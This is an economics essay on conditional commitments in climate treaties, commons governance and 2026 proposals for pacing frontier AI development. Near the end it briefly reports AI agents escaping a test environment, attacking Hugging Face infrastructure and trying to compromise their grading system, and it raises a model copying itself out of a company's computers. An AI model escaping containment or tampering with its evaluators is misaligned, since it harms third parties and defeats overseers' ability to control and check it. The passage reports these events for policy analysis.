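Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, suggest that countries write such offers into national law. They took the idea from a compact among American states, whose members will give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once they hold enough votes to decide the election. In their example, country A passes a law to cut 1 ton of carbon for every 2 tons cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tons a year. Countries B, C and D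 each offer 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. (The figures are only illustrative, since 34 billion tons is about three times what the world emits.)

Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, turn the idea into a procedure that the parties repeat:

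1. Each party makes two statements of the form "I will contribute x if the total reaches y".
2. The mechanism looks for combinations of contributions that fit at least one statement from every party, and chooses the one with the largest total.
3. If there is none, every party does what it would have done without the mechanism.
4. The parties see the result and make new statements in the next round.

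Suppose the ten countries start at 1 unit each. Each now offers "1 unit if the total is 10" and "4 units if the total is 40". The mechanism selects 4 units each, and every country's payoff rises from 9.5 to 32. In the next round, each can repeat the offer of 4 units and add "10 units if the total is 100". If one country declines to go further, all ten stay at 4. Each party makes two offers so that it can propose something better while protecting what the group has already achieved. A country that offered only the 10 units would risk sending everyone back to 1.

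A party's statement is *unexploitable* if nothing the others say can leave that party worse off than in the previous round. The main theorem is that if parties make only unexploitable statements that seem at least as good for them given the others' last statements, the process settles only on efficient outcomes. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends this to parties that can contribute in several ways, such as cutting emissions and paying into a fund, and that do not know one another's preferences.

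In the 2022 laboratory experiment, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when participants knew one another's payoffs. Oechssler cites a 2025 experiment by Casari and others in which the mechanism worked in groups of up to 15. A similar scheme has raised more than €60,000 for Ukraine. Donors promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised to give as much. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) also found that people contributed more when they could make conditional commitments through a mediator.

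An efficient outcome can still be very unequal. Suppose one country never offers more than 1 unit, and the other nine accept this and abate 9 each. The holdout gets 81.5 and the others get 41.5 each. Later rounds cannot take this advantage away, because the holdout agrees only to changes that leave it no worse off. Governments plan further ahead than the parties in the theorem, so one of them might hold out to gain this advantage.

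### Negotiating one number for everyone

A uniform common commitment removes most of this room for manoeuvre. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared it with two other ways of negotiating. They put 500 participants in groups of four. In the main treatments, group members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a common project. Joining the talks was voluntary.

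Under individual pledges, as in the Paris Agreement, each participant committed only itself. Under a tailored agreement, like the one negotiators attempted for Kyoto, the group had to agree unanimously on a separate figure for each member. Under the uniform rule, each participant proposed a single minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound them all.

| | Individual pledges | Tailored agreement | Uniform minimum |
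|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the talks | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Talks that reached agreement | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| Investment, as a share of the best level | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Investment when nobody enforced the agreement | 34% | 34% | 52% |

The uniform rule works because whoever makes the lowest proposal can raise everyone's contribution by raising their own offer, and never has to contribute more than the others. The tailored talks usually failed because each participant wanted a figure that favoured itself. When all four had the same wealth and gains, the tailored agreement did about as well as the uniform one (58% and 57%).

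The uniform rule did better than individual pledges even without enforcement. Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under the uniform rule, compared with 11 under individual pledges. Individual pledges also did badly in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2024), which tested them among other voluntary measures.

The rule's outcome depends heavily on which countries take part. Three blocs that favour carbon prices of $20, $50 and $110 would get $50 from a majority vote but only $20 from the uniform rule, which adopts the lowest proposal. With nearly 200 countries, the lowest proposal might well be zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this and suggest starting with a club of large economies, which would bring in others later with border taxes and financial support.

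### What entry-into-force clauses have done

States make conditional commitments most often through minimum participation clauses. In the ten-country model, if a treaty takes effect only when all ten ratify, each country's payoff is 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it, so all ten ratify. If six are enough, exactly six ratify. Each member then gets 22 and each outsider 39.5, but members stay because leaving would end the treaty and reduce their payoff to 9.5.

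| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two-thirds of the 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals | 1989 |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | All 44 states on a list | Not yet |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | 2016 |

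The Paris clause probably had little effect on emissions. The parties met the threshold within ten months, but each had chosen its own target, so ratifying committed a government to little beyond what it had already announced. The agreement's early entry into force did have one legal effect, because a party cannot give notice of withdrawal for the first three years. The first American withdrawal therefore could not take effect until November 2020.

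The Kyoto clause changed behaviour, though it is less clear that it reduced emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions and Russia for about 17%. Once the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia. Russia used this position to win concessions. Negotiators in 2001 nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, and in May 2004 President Putin promised to speed up ratification just as the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified that November. Its target required no cuts, because its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy.

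The test ban cannot enter into force until every state on its list ratifies it, and 30 years later several, including India, Pakistan and the United States, still have not. In theory, requiring everyone makes every state decisive, but that gives them all a reason to join only if they all want the treaty. Participants in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues also tended to insist on full membership, and they often ended up with no organisation. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) point out that larger groups are more likely to contain people who disagree, which makes it harder to form an institution by unanimous consent.

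### Lower thresholds, vague conditions and withdrawal

Negotiators who foresee a holdout can set a lower threshold from the start. The treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, which entered into force in January 2026, needed only 60 ratifications, from any countries. States can also lower a threshold later. In the model, if nine countries have ratified a treaty that requires ten, they would gain by lowering the threshold. The tenth country knows this, so the original threshold puts little pressure on it to ratify.

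Conditions are also hard to check unless they are numerical. Around 2010, the European Union offered to raise its 2020 target from a 20% cut in emissions to 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The offer gave no figure for either condition, and the EU kept its target at 20%. Heitzig and Oechssler's team find that very few pledges under the Paris Agreement are conditional on what others do, and that most of the conditional ones are too vague to have much effect. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that parties also have to reveal their commitment strategies to one another, even when the conditions are precise.

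Conditional pledges may also do little to persuade voters abroad. *Conditionality and the politics of climate change* reports that only unconditional pledges increased foreign publics' support for more ambitious policy. Most publics favoured making part of their own country's pledge conditional, but only if the unconditional part was already ambitious.

A threshold deters countries from staying out at the start but not from leaving later. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. National laws are no safer, since a new parliament can repeal them. Heitzig and colleagues assume full compliance in their simulations. They suggest that citizens could sue a government that broke its own law, and that laws could reduce each country's effort gradually if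 others did less, so that one failure would not end all cooperation. Such laws would punish a defector automatically, but the other countries would have to abate less, which also hurts them. A deposit avoids this problem, because a country that abandons its share forfeits its money while the others can keep abating.

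## What institutional economics adds: bargaining costs, monitoring and layered governance

A deposit scheme works only if somebody runs the fund, checks what each country has done and settles disputes about the results. Most of the models so far leave this work out or treat it as free. Institutional economics studies what it costs and who will do it.

### The cost of agreeing and the gaps in agreements

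*Transaction costs* are the costs of making and running an agreement, as opposed to the costs of doing what it requires. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, give the example of two states that build a dam together. The states' transaction costs include the negotiations and the administration but not the concrete. Under the International Coffee Agreements, which began in the early 1960s, transaction costs included collecting reports from importing countries on what the exporters had shipped.

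Transaction costs usually rise with the number of parties. Ten countries negotiating in pairs would need 45 sets of talks, and 195 would need 18,915. A single conference avoids this but is slow. Koremenos and her co-authors note that the forty or so parties to a typical commodity agreement renegotiate it much less often than the G7 countries do their monetary agreements. Even small costs can matter a great deal, as the cost of attending the talks did in the telescope example.

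An *incomplete contract* is an agreement that does not cover every situation, because the parties cannot foresee them all or because spelling them out would cost too much. The negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 planned for such gaps. The treaty has no end date, and for the first thirty years the parties met regularly and could change it only unanimously. During that period they added a ban on extracting resources. Since then, any party has been able to press for renegotiation under majority rule.

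Gaps in the rules are a problem for mechanism design because a mechanism has to assign an outcome to every set of reports. If something happens that the rules do not cover, the parties have to bargain again, and some may be in a much weaker position than when they signed. For example, the Kyoto and Paris agreements cover emissions but leave investment in clean technology to each country, partly because nobody can describe future technologies precisely enough to put them in a treaty. Because of this gap, countries that invest heavily face demands for deeper cuts, as described earlier.

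### Who checks the enforcers

Besides his circle of guards, Hurwicz suggested several other ways to enforce rules without an endless chain of guards. Some enforcement is mechanical, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials enforce the rules because they believe in them. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, and ambitious officials may expose it to advance their own careers.

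Only some of these work between states. Voters can remove their own government but not a foreign one, and they may be happy for their government to break a treaty if it saves them money. A deposit comes close to automatic enforcement, but someone still has to judge whether a country did its share.

Another approach is to use national courts. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, each country prosecutes its own firms for bribing foreign officials, and central inspectors check that it does. The inspectors therefore watch a few dozen governments instead of many thousands of firms. But they cannot force a government to prosecute, so the system depends on governments caring what the others think of them.

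### Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight features shared by communities that had managed a forest, fishery or irrigation system successfully for a long time. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies and coded 77 cases from them, splitting three of the features into two each. The table uses their counts to show how often management succeeded with and without each feature.

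| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
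| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems organise the work in layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

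Success was more common where a feature was present, but this doesn't prove that the features caused it. Many cases had no information on some principles, and a community that gets on well may find it easier both to agree on rules and to look after its forest. Cause and effect can also run the other way. One study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble.

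### Which principles work for the whole world

The first principle transfers least well to global problems. Fishing villages control their catch mainly by keeping outsiders out, but every country uses the atmosphere and none can be excluded. A climate club gets around this by restricting outsiders' trade with its members instead.

It is also difficult to match benefits to contributions. In the communal irrigation systems of Taos, New Mexico, a farmer's water share and maintenance duties both depend on how much land the farmer owns, and in a drought everyone gets enough to survive. Countries don't benefit from emissions cuts in proportion to how much they cut. A low-lying island, for example, may gain most from cuts made by large emitters elsewhere. Payments between countries could narrow this gap, but they would need enforcing too.

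Rules that suit local conditions are easier to carry over, since countries can set different targets or choose their own policies. Participation in making the rules carries over almost too well, because consensus lets each state block a change as well as help make it. The seventh principle seems to hold automatically, as no government stands above states, but trade law can act like such a government if it stops a group of countries from putting tariffs on outsiders.

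Monitoring also works between countries if they design for it. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section at a time, so they can easily see whether a neighbour is taking too much. The coffee agreements similarly asked importers what exporters had shipped, instead of relying only on the exporters' word. However, while a farmer can watch neighbours during irrigation, each of 195 countries has little reason to pay for monitoring the others.

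States often leave penalties out of their treaties, and Koremenos (2011) argues that they sometimes do so deliberately and rely on informal punishment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no punishment provisions, while the coffee agreements set them out in detail. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) finds formal ways to settle disputes in about half of a random sample of international agreements but in less than a third of the environmental ones.

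Layered governance is easy to copy, but it has the weakest support in the review. The local cases may also have succeeded because users could withhold the resource from those who broke the rules, which states cannot do with the climate. For example, the layers of an irrigation system often follow the branches of its canals, so farmers on the main canal can withhold water from a branch that breaks the rules.

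### Many authorities instead of one

Ostrom recommended *polycentric governance*, in which many overlapping authorities make their own rules at different scales. Cities and provinces can act without waiting for a global treaty, because cutting emissions often brings local benefits such as cleaner air. They can try different policies and copy the ones that work, and a policy that fails in one place does not stop the others. People also tend to cooperate more readily with those they know and trust.

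The main objection is that the governing units still free-ride on one another. Suppose that in the ten-country climate model each unit of abatement also brings a local benefit of 2 to the country that makes it. A country acting alone now abates 3 units instead of 1, but the efficient level rises from 10 to 12. The shortfall remains 9 because each country still ignores the benefits to the other nine.

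Moving decisions to a lower level can even make things worse. If each country left the decision to ten identical cities, and there were no local benefits, each city would consider only a tenth of the national benefit, and the country's total abatement would fall from 1 unit to 0.1. A province that acts alone may also lose its steel mill to a neighbour with weaker rules. Ostrom acknowledged both free-riding and leakage as problems. The case for polycentric governance supports starting before there is a treaty, but gives little support for doing without one.

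### Matching the treaty to the problem

Ostrom looked for what successful communities had in common. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, instead started from the problems states face and predicted what kind of institution they would create. They proposed 16 conjectures and asked other researchers to test them in eight case studies, ranging from aviation to prisoners of war. The table gives some of the results.

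| Feature of the problem | Predicted design | Case studies that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation to cheat | Fewer members | 0 of 3 |
| Uncertainty about what other states want | Stricter membership rules | 2 of 2 |
| Disputes over how to divide the gains | More members | 3 of 3, one with qualifications |
| Disputes over how to divide the gains | More issues in one agreement | 1 of 2 |
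| Some states contribute much more | More control for those states | 1 of 1, with qualifications |
| Many states | Less control for each state | 0 of 1 |
| Uncertainty about future conditions | More power for each state to block decisions | 2 of 2 |
| Uncertainty about future conditions | More flexible terms | 5 of 5 |

Demanding entry requirements, such as the reforms the World Trade Organization asks of new members, deter states that do not intend to cooperate. Adding issues to a negotiation lets a state that loses on one issue gain on another. Flexible terms, such as an *escape clause* that lets a state suspend an obligation in an emergency, make it safer to sign when the future is uncertain.

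Nearly 70% of the findings across all the conjectures were strongly positive and about 11% were strongly negative. The first row was the biggest surprise, because Koremenos and her co-authors had expected states to keep likely cheats out. But if German factories pollute a river that flows to the Netherlands, a treaty without Germany is useless to the Dutch. States also rarely expel one another.

Eight case studies are not a strong test of the framework, because the researchers chose which conjectures to examine and nobody asked them to compare it with rival explanations. Random samples of treaties are more convincing. In one sample of 149 agreements, 24% of human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4% of economic agreements. This counts against the political scientist Alexander Wendt's view that states prefer rigid rules where moral norms are strong, but it does not show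 that escape clauses make treaties work better.

### Why shallow pledges attract many countries

Under the Paris Agreement's *pledge-and-review* procedure, each country sets its own target and revises it every five years. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, models this as a game in which each country proposes only its own contribution. The pledges take effect only if every country accepts the whole set. If any country refuses, they all wait and start again.

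If countries know exactly how much the others dislike delay, each can lower its pledge slightly without causing a refusal, and they keep doing so until none offers more than it would have done alone. In practice, a government's patience depends on domestic events that others cannot predict, so a country that lowers its pledge runs some risk that another will refuse and hold out for a better deal. This risk leads each country to pledge as if it gave the others' payoffs a weight w. Harstad shows that w is at most one-half under fairly natural assumptions and close to zero if there is little uncertainty. In talks like those for Kyoto, where countries bargain over everyone's cuts together, he takes w to be 1.

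As explained earlier, the largest stable treaty has 1 + 2/w members, so attracting 195 countries requires w to be about 1/97. The table applies this to the climate model with 195 countries and b = c = 1, and measures everything relative to each country acting alone.

| Treaty | Extra abatement per member | Total extra abatement | Member's gain | Outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, w = 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
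| 195 members, w = 1/97 | 2 | 390 | 386 | none |
| 28 committed members, w = 1 | 27 | 756 | 364.5 | 756 |
| 37 committed members, w = 1 | 36 | 1,332 | 648 | 1,332 |
| Full cooperation | 194 | 37,830 | 18,818 | none |

Pledges do much better than a treaty that only three countries would join. But Harstad assumes that some countries will take part whatever the procedure, perhaps because they have other ties, as EU members do. Members prefer the deep treaty when 37 countries are committed, the number that had targets under Kyoto, and pledges when 28 or fewer are. Harstad argues that the model can explain the move from Kyoto to Paris, because seven countries declined targets for Kyoto's second period and the EU had 28 members at the time.

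The move away from Kyoto may have suited the committed countries better than the rest of the world. In the model, 28 deeply committed countries cut emissions almost twice as much as 195 countries making pledges, and outsiders gain almost twice as much as they would by joining in. Harstad finds this consistent with developing countries' wish to continue with Kyoto.

Harstad chose the value 1/97 to match wide membership, so wide membership is not evidence for the model. The extra effort is also too small to settle whether such pledges go beyond what countries had already planned.

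Shallow pledges are at least easy to keep. If countries cannot invest in clean technology and one breach permanently ends cooperation, they comply as long as w is no more than twice the discount factor. A Kyoto-style treaty then needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, while shallow pledges need only about 0.005. In a summary of *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad suggests that trade penalties could be most useful for letting countries negotiate deeper cuts without losing too many members.

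### How nuclear operators police one another

Firms sometimes monitor one another more closely than states do. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives see one another's at a yearly meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

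Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why companies accepted this. They believed that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, so each had a stake in how the others ran their plants. Federal law increased that stake by making all reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. Most companies were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share their safety problems without helping a rival.

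INPO could also rely on a government regulator. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Safety improved across the industry after 1979, but the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

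Copies of the model have been less successful where some of these conditions were missing. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded a similar association in 1989, but it had no worldwide regulator behind it. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when three of its reactors melted down in 2011. The American chemical industry started a safety programme, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties.

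The nuclear case therefore supports peer review among firms that share the damage from an accident, compete little and answer to a regulator that can close them down. Developers of advanced AI, some of which now let outside evaluators work inside the company, may share the damage from a disaster, but they compete fiercely for customers.

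## Rival firms and rival states: proposals for pacing frontier AI

American nuclear operators accepted one another's inspections partly because a government regulator could close their plants. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, have no common regulator, and their governments are rivals too. In 2026, some of these companies' leaders began asking for *pacing*, which means limiting how fast their companies advance AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

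### What a government can and cannot do

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that can each pause or race to build stronger AI. Survival is worth 1 to each. Control of the technology is worth 4, which they share equally unless one of them races alone and takes it all. Each rival's payoff falls by 0.8 if it races and by 0.2 if it pauses.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to one rival |
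|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It races alone | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other races | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Gan's model is a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, in which racing yields 0.7 more than pausing if the other country pauses and 0.4 more if it races. The same numbers could describe two firms in one country, whose government can fine any firm that races. A fine above 0.7 makes pausing a dominant strategy, and the government can collect it even from a firm that never agreed to the rule.

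The same problem arises between countries. Nobody can fine a government for racing, and if the other country races, a government gets a payoff of 0.6 by stopping all its own firms and 1.0 by letting them race too.

If a government puts the risk of racing alone at 40% instead of 20%, it expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 from racing alone. That is less than the 2.5 it gets from a joint pause, so it has no reason to cheat a partner it trusts. With the other numbers unchanged, the game becomes an assurance game once the risk passes about 34%. Two governments that read the same evidence differently may therefore be playing different games.

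### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and a later copy lists 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge can be enough for coordination in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

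Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build the next AI faster. The other is an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them.

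Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives *embedded evaluators*, experts from an outside body, the kind of access its own employees have. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

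Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes how the options within the third step differ in difficulty. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Shared testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a general slowdown or pause the hardest.

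*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones, and the government could block models whose safety lagged behind their capabilities. Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

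| Measure | Who has to act | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | One company | Unilateral |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | One company | Unilateral |
| A pledge to slow down if every rival does | All the rival companies | Conditional |
| Shared limits on training | Companies in democratic countries | Conditional, and probably needs a state's permission |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every company | A legislature | Needs a state |
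| A speed limit that covers China | At least two governments | Needs states, and is conditional between them |

*Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, reported that Anthropic had made a promise of the third kind in June and predicted that it would never bind because one rival would always refuse. An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. Conditions can also weaken safety. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic has reserved the option of lowering its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without such safeguards.

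### How others responded

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected only public releases to slow while research continued. If so, the risks of recursive self-improvement would remain, because it happens inside the companies.

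President Trump has favoured light regulation and wants to stay ahead of China. On 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

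The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which could later be written into law. Hindustan Times reports that other technology leaders attended the White House meeting without signing, including the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD. The Paris climate agreement also lets its members decide how much to do, but nearly every country joined it.

### What a delay buys

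Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, report these estimates:

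| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | not estimated |
| 14-day wait after every model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

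The training delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Similarly, a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little evidence. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay, but even several times 3 days would be less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain.

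A single company's restraint could still matter if others copied it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that other companies often adopt Anthropic's practices once job candidates cite them as a reason for choosing Anthropic. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

### Whether outsiders can check

*Tech Trenches* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts. The newsletter does believe that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

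Embedded evaluators are the main reply to this objection. Before Amodei's second essay, the nonprofit METR had already used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports this estimate, which was unflattering to a company calling for a slowdown. Evaluators with enough access can therefore learn things that matter for pacing.

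Outside auditors cannot make a company act on what they find. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that outside audits would remain "company-controlled" until companies settled and published the measures they were committing to. The White House accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Peer inspectors at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had little effect until the regulator closed it. Amodei likewise wrote that only a law could ensure wide compliance in AI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

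### Why competitors may not simply agree

Competition law deliberately keeps rival firms in a prisoner's dilemma, because customers usually gain when a cartel breaks down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Others, such as agreements between competitors solely to limit output, are illegal *per se*, so courts will not consider any justification for them.

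Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to succeed as a defense. Competitors would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but such an agreement would not require anyone to slow down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial antitrust protection.

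Amodei wants the government to mediate or to waive the antitrust rules. A useful waiver would have to cover the limits he wants on companies' computing power, the kind of training runs they do, and their use of AI to improve AI. It would also have to cover joint checkpoints, at which a model with a given dangerous ability must pass safety tests before work on it continues. Companies would need permission to share details of their training plans, since nobody could check the limits without them. Even with such a waiver, they could face private lawsuits, shareholders' claims against directors, and state AI laws.

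Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to address safety, which is true of unilateral steps such as embedded evaluators. A law imposing the same waiting period on every company would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

One objection to a waiver is that pacing favours the companies already in front. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The objection is strong against limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. It is weaker against a legally required waiting period, which would apply only to models much stronger than earlier ones and would give smaller rivals time to catch up. A cap on everyone's computing power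 could instead freeze the present ranking.

### A fee on cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, looks for a scheme that works without compelling anyone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things people can.) The paper starts from a model in which companies race even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose two companies are racing to build an AI system that is worth 25 and costs the first company 10 to launch. The system has an 80% chance of being safe, and if it is unsafe, each company loses 50. The first to launch takes 80% of the value and the other takes 20%.

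- The first company gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 50 − 10 = −4.
- The second gets 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 50 = −6.

Both companies would be better off if nobody launched, but a company that expects its rival to launch would rather go first. The possible disaster deters neither, because it would harm a company equally whether it leads or follows. With these numbers, companies race at a loss when the system is worth between about 21 and 31, a range Kapelko calls the "Suicide Region". The range disappears once the chance of a safe launch reaches about 93%.

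Under one proposal, a neutral matchmaker arranges for companies to share computing power, data or designs, because rivals find such deals expensive to organise themselves. Each deal makes both companies more valuable but also brings a launch closer, leaving less time for safety research. The matchmaker therefore charges a fee equal to the deal's expected harm, which economists call a *Pigouvian* charge, after Arthur Pigou. The fees pay for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend.

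Suppose a deal raises the combined value of two companies from 50 to 60 and brings the launch forward by 0.4 years. If each lost year of research adds 16 percentage points to the chance of disaster, the deal adds 6.4 points, and the fee is 0.064 × 50 = 3.2. The companies keep 6.8 of their gain of 10, so they use the matchmaker as long as arranging the deal themselves would cost more than 3.2. To stop companies it has introduced from dealing directly next time, the matchmaker excludes any that do from later deals.

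The scheme collects money only while the fee is less than the gain. If the disaster cost were set at 500 to include harm to people outside the companies, the fee would be 32, and no company would pay it. A company that makes no deals pays nothing and can race as before. Kapelko proves that the dangerous range closes in finite time, but only if the money goes to research that improves safety without making AI much more capable. Some alignment research does both, and if too much of the money ends up advancing capabilities, more deals make the race worse. The proof is also of little help if a company launches before the range has closed.

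### Plans for when prevention fails

Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies would act together if prevention failed. A model might, for example, copy itself out of a company's computers without being able to improve itself further. Preparing for such events benefits everyone, but the company that does it bears the expense, so companies tend to prepare too little.

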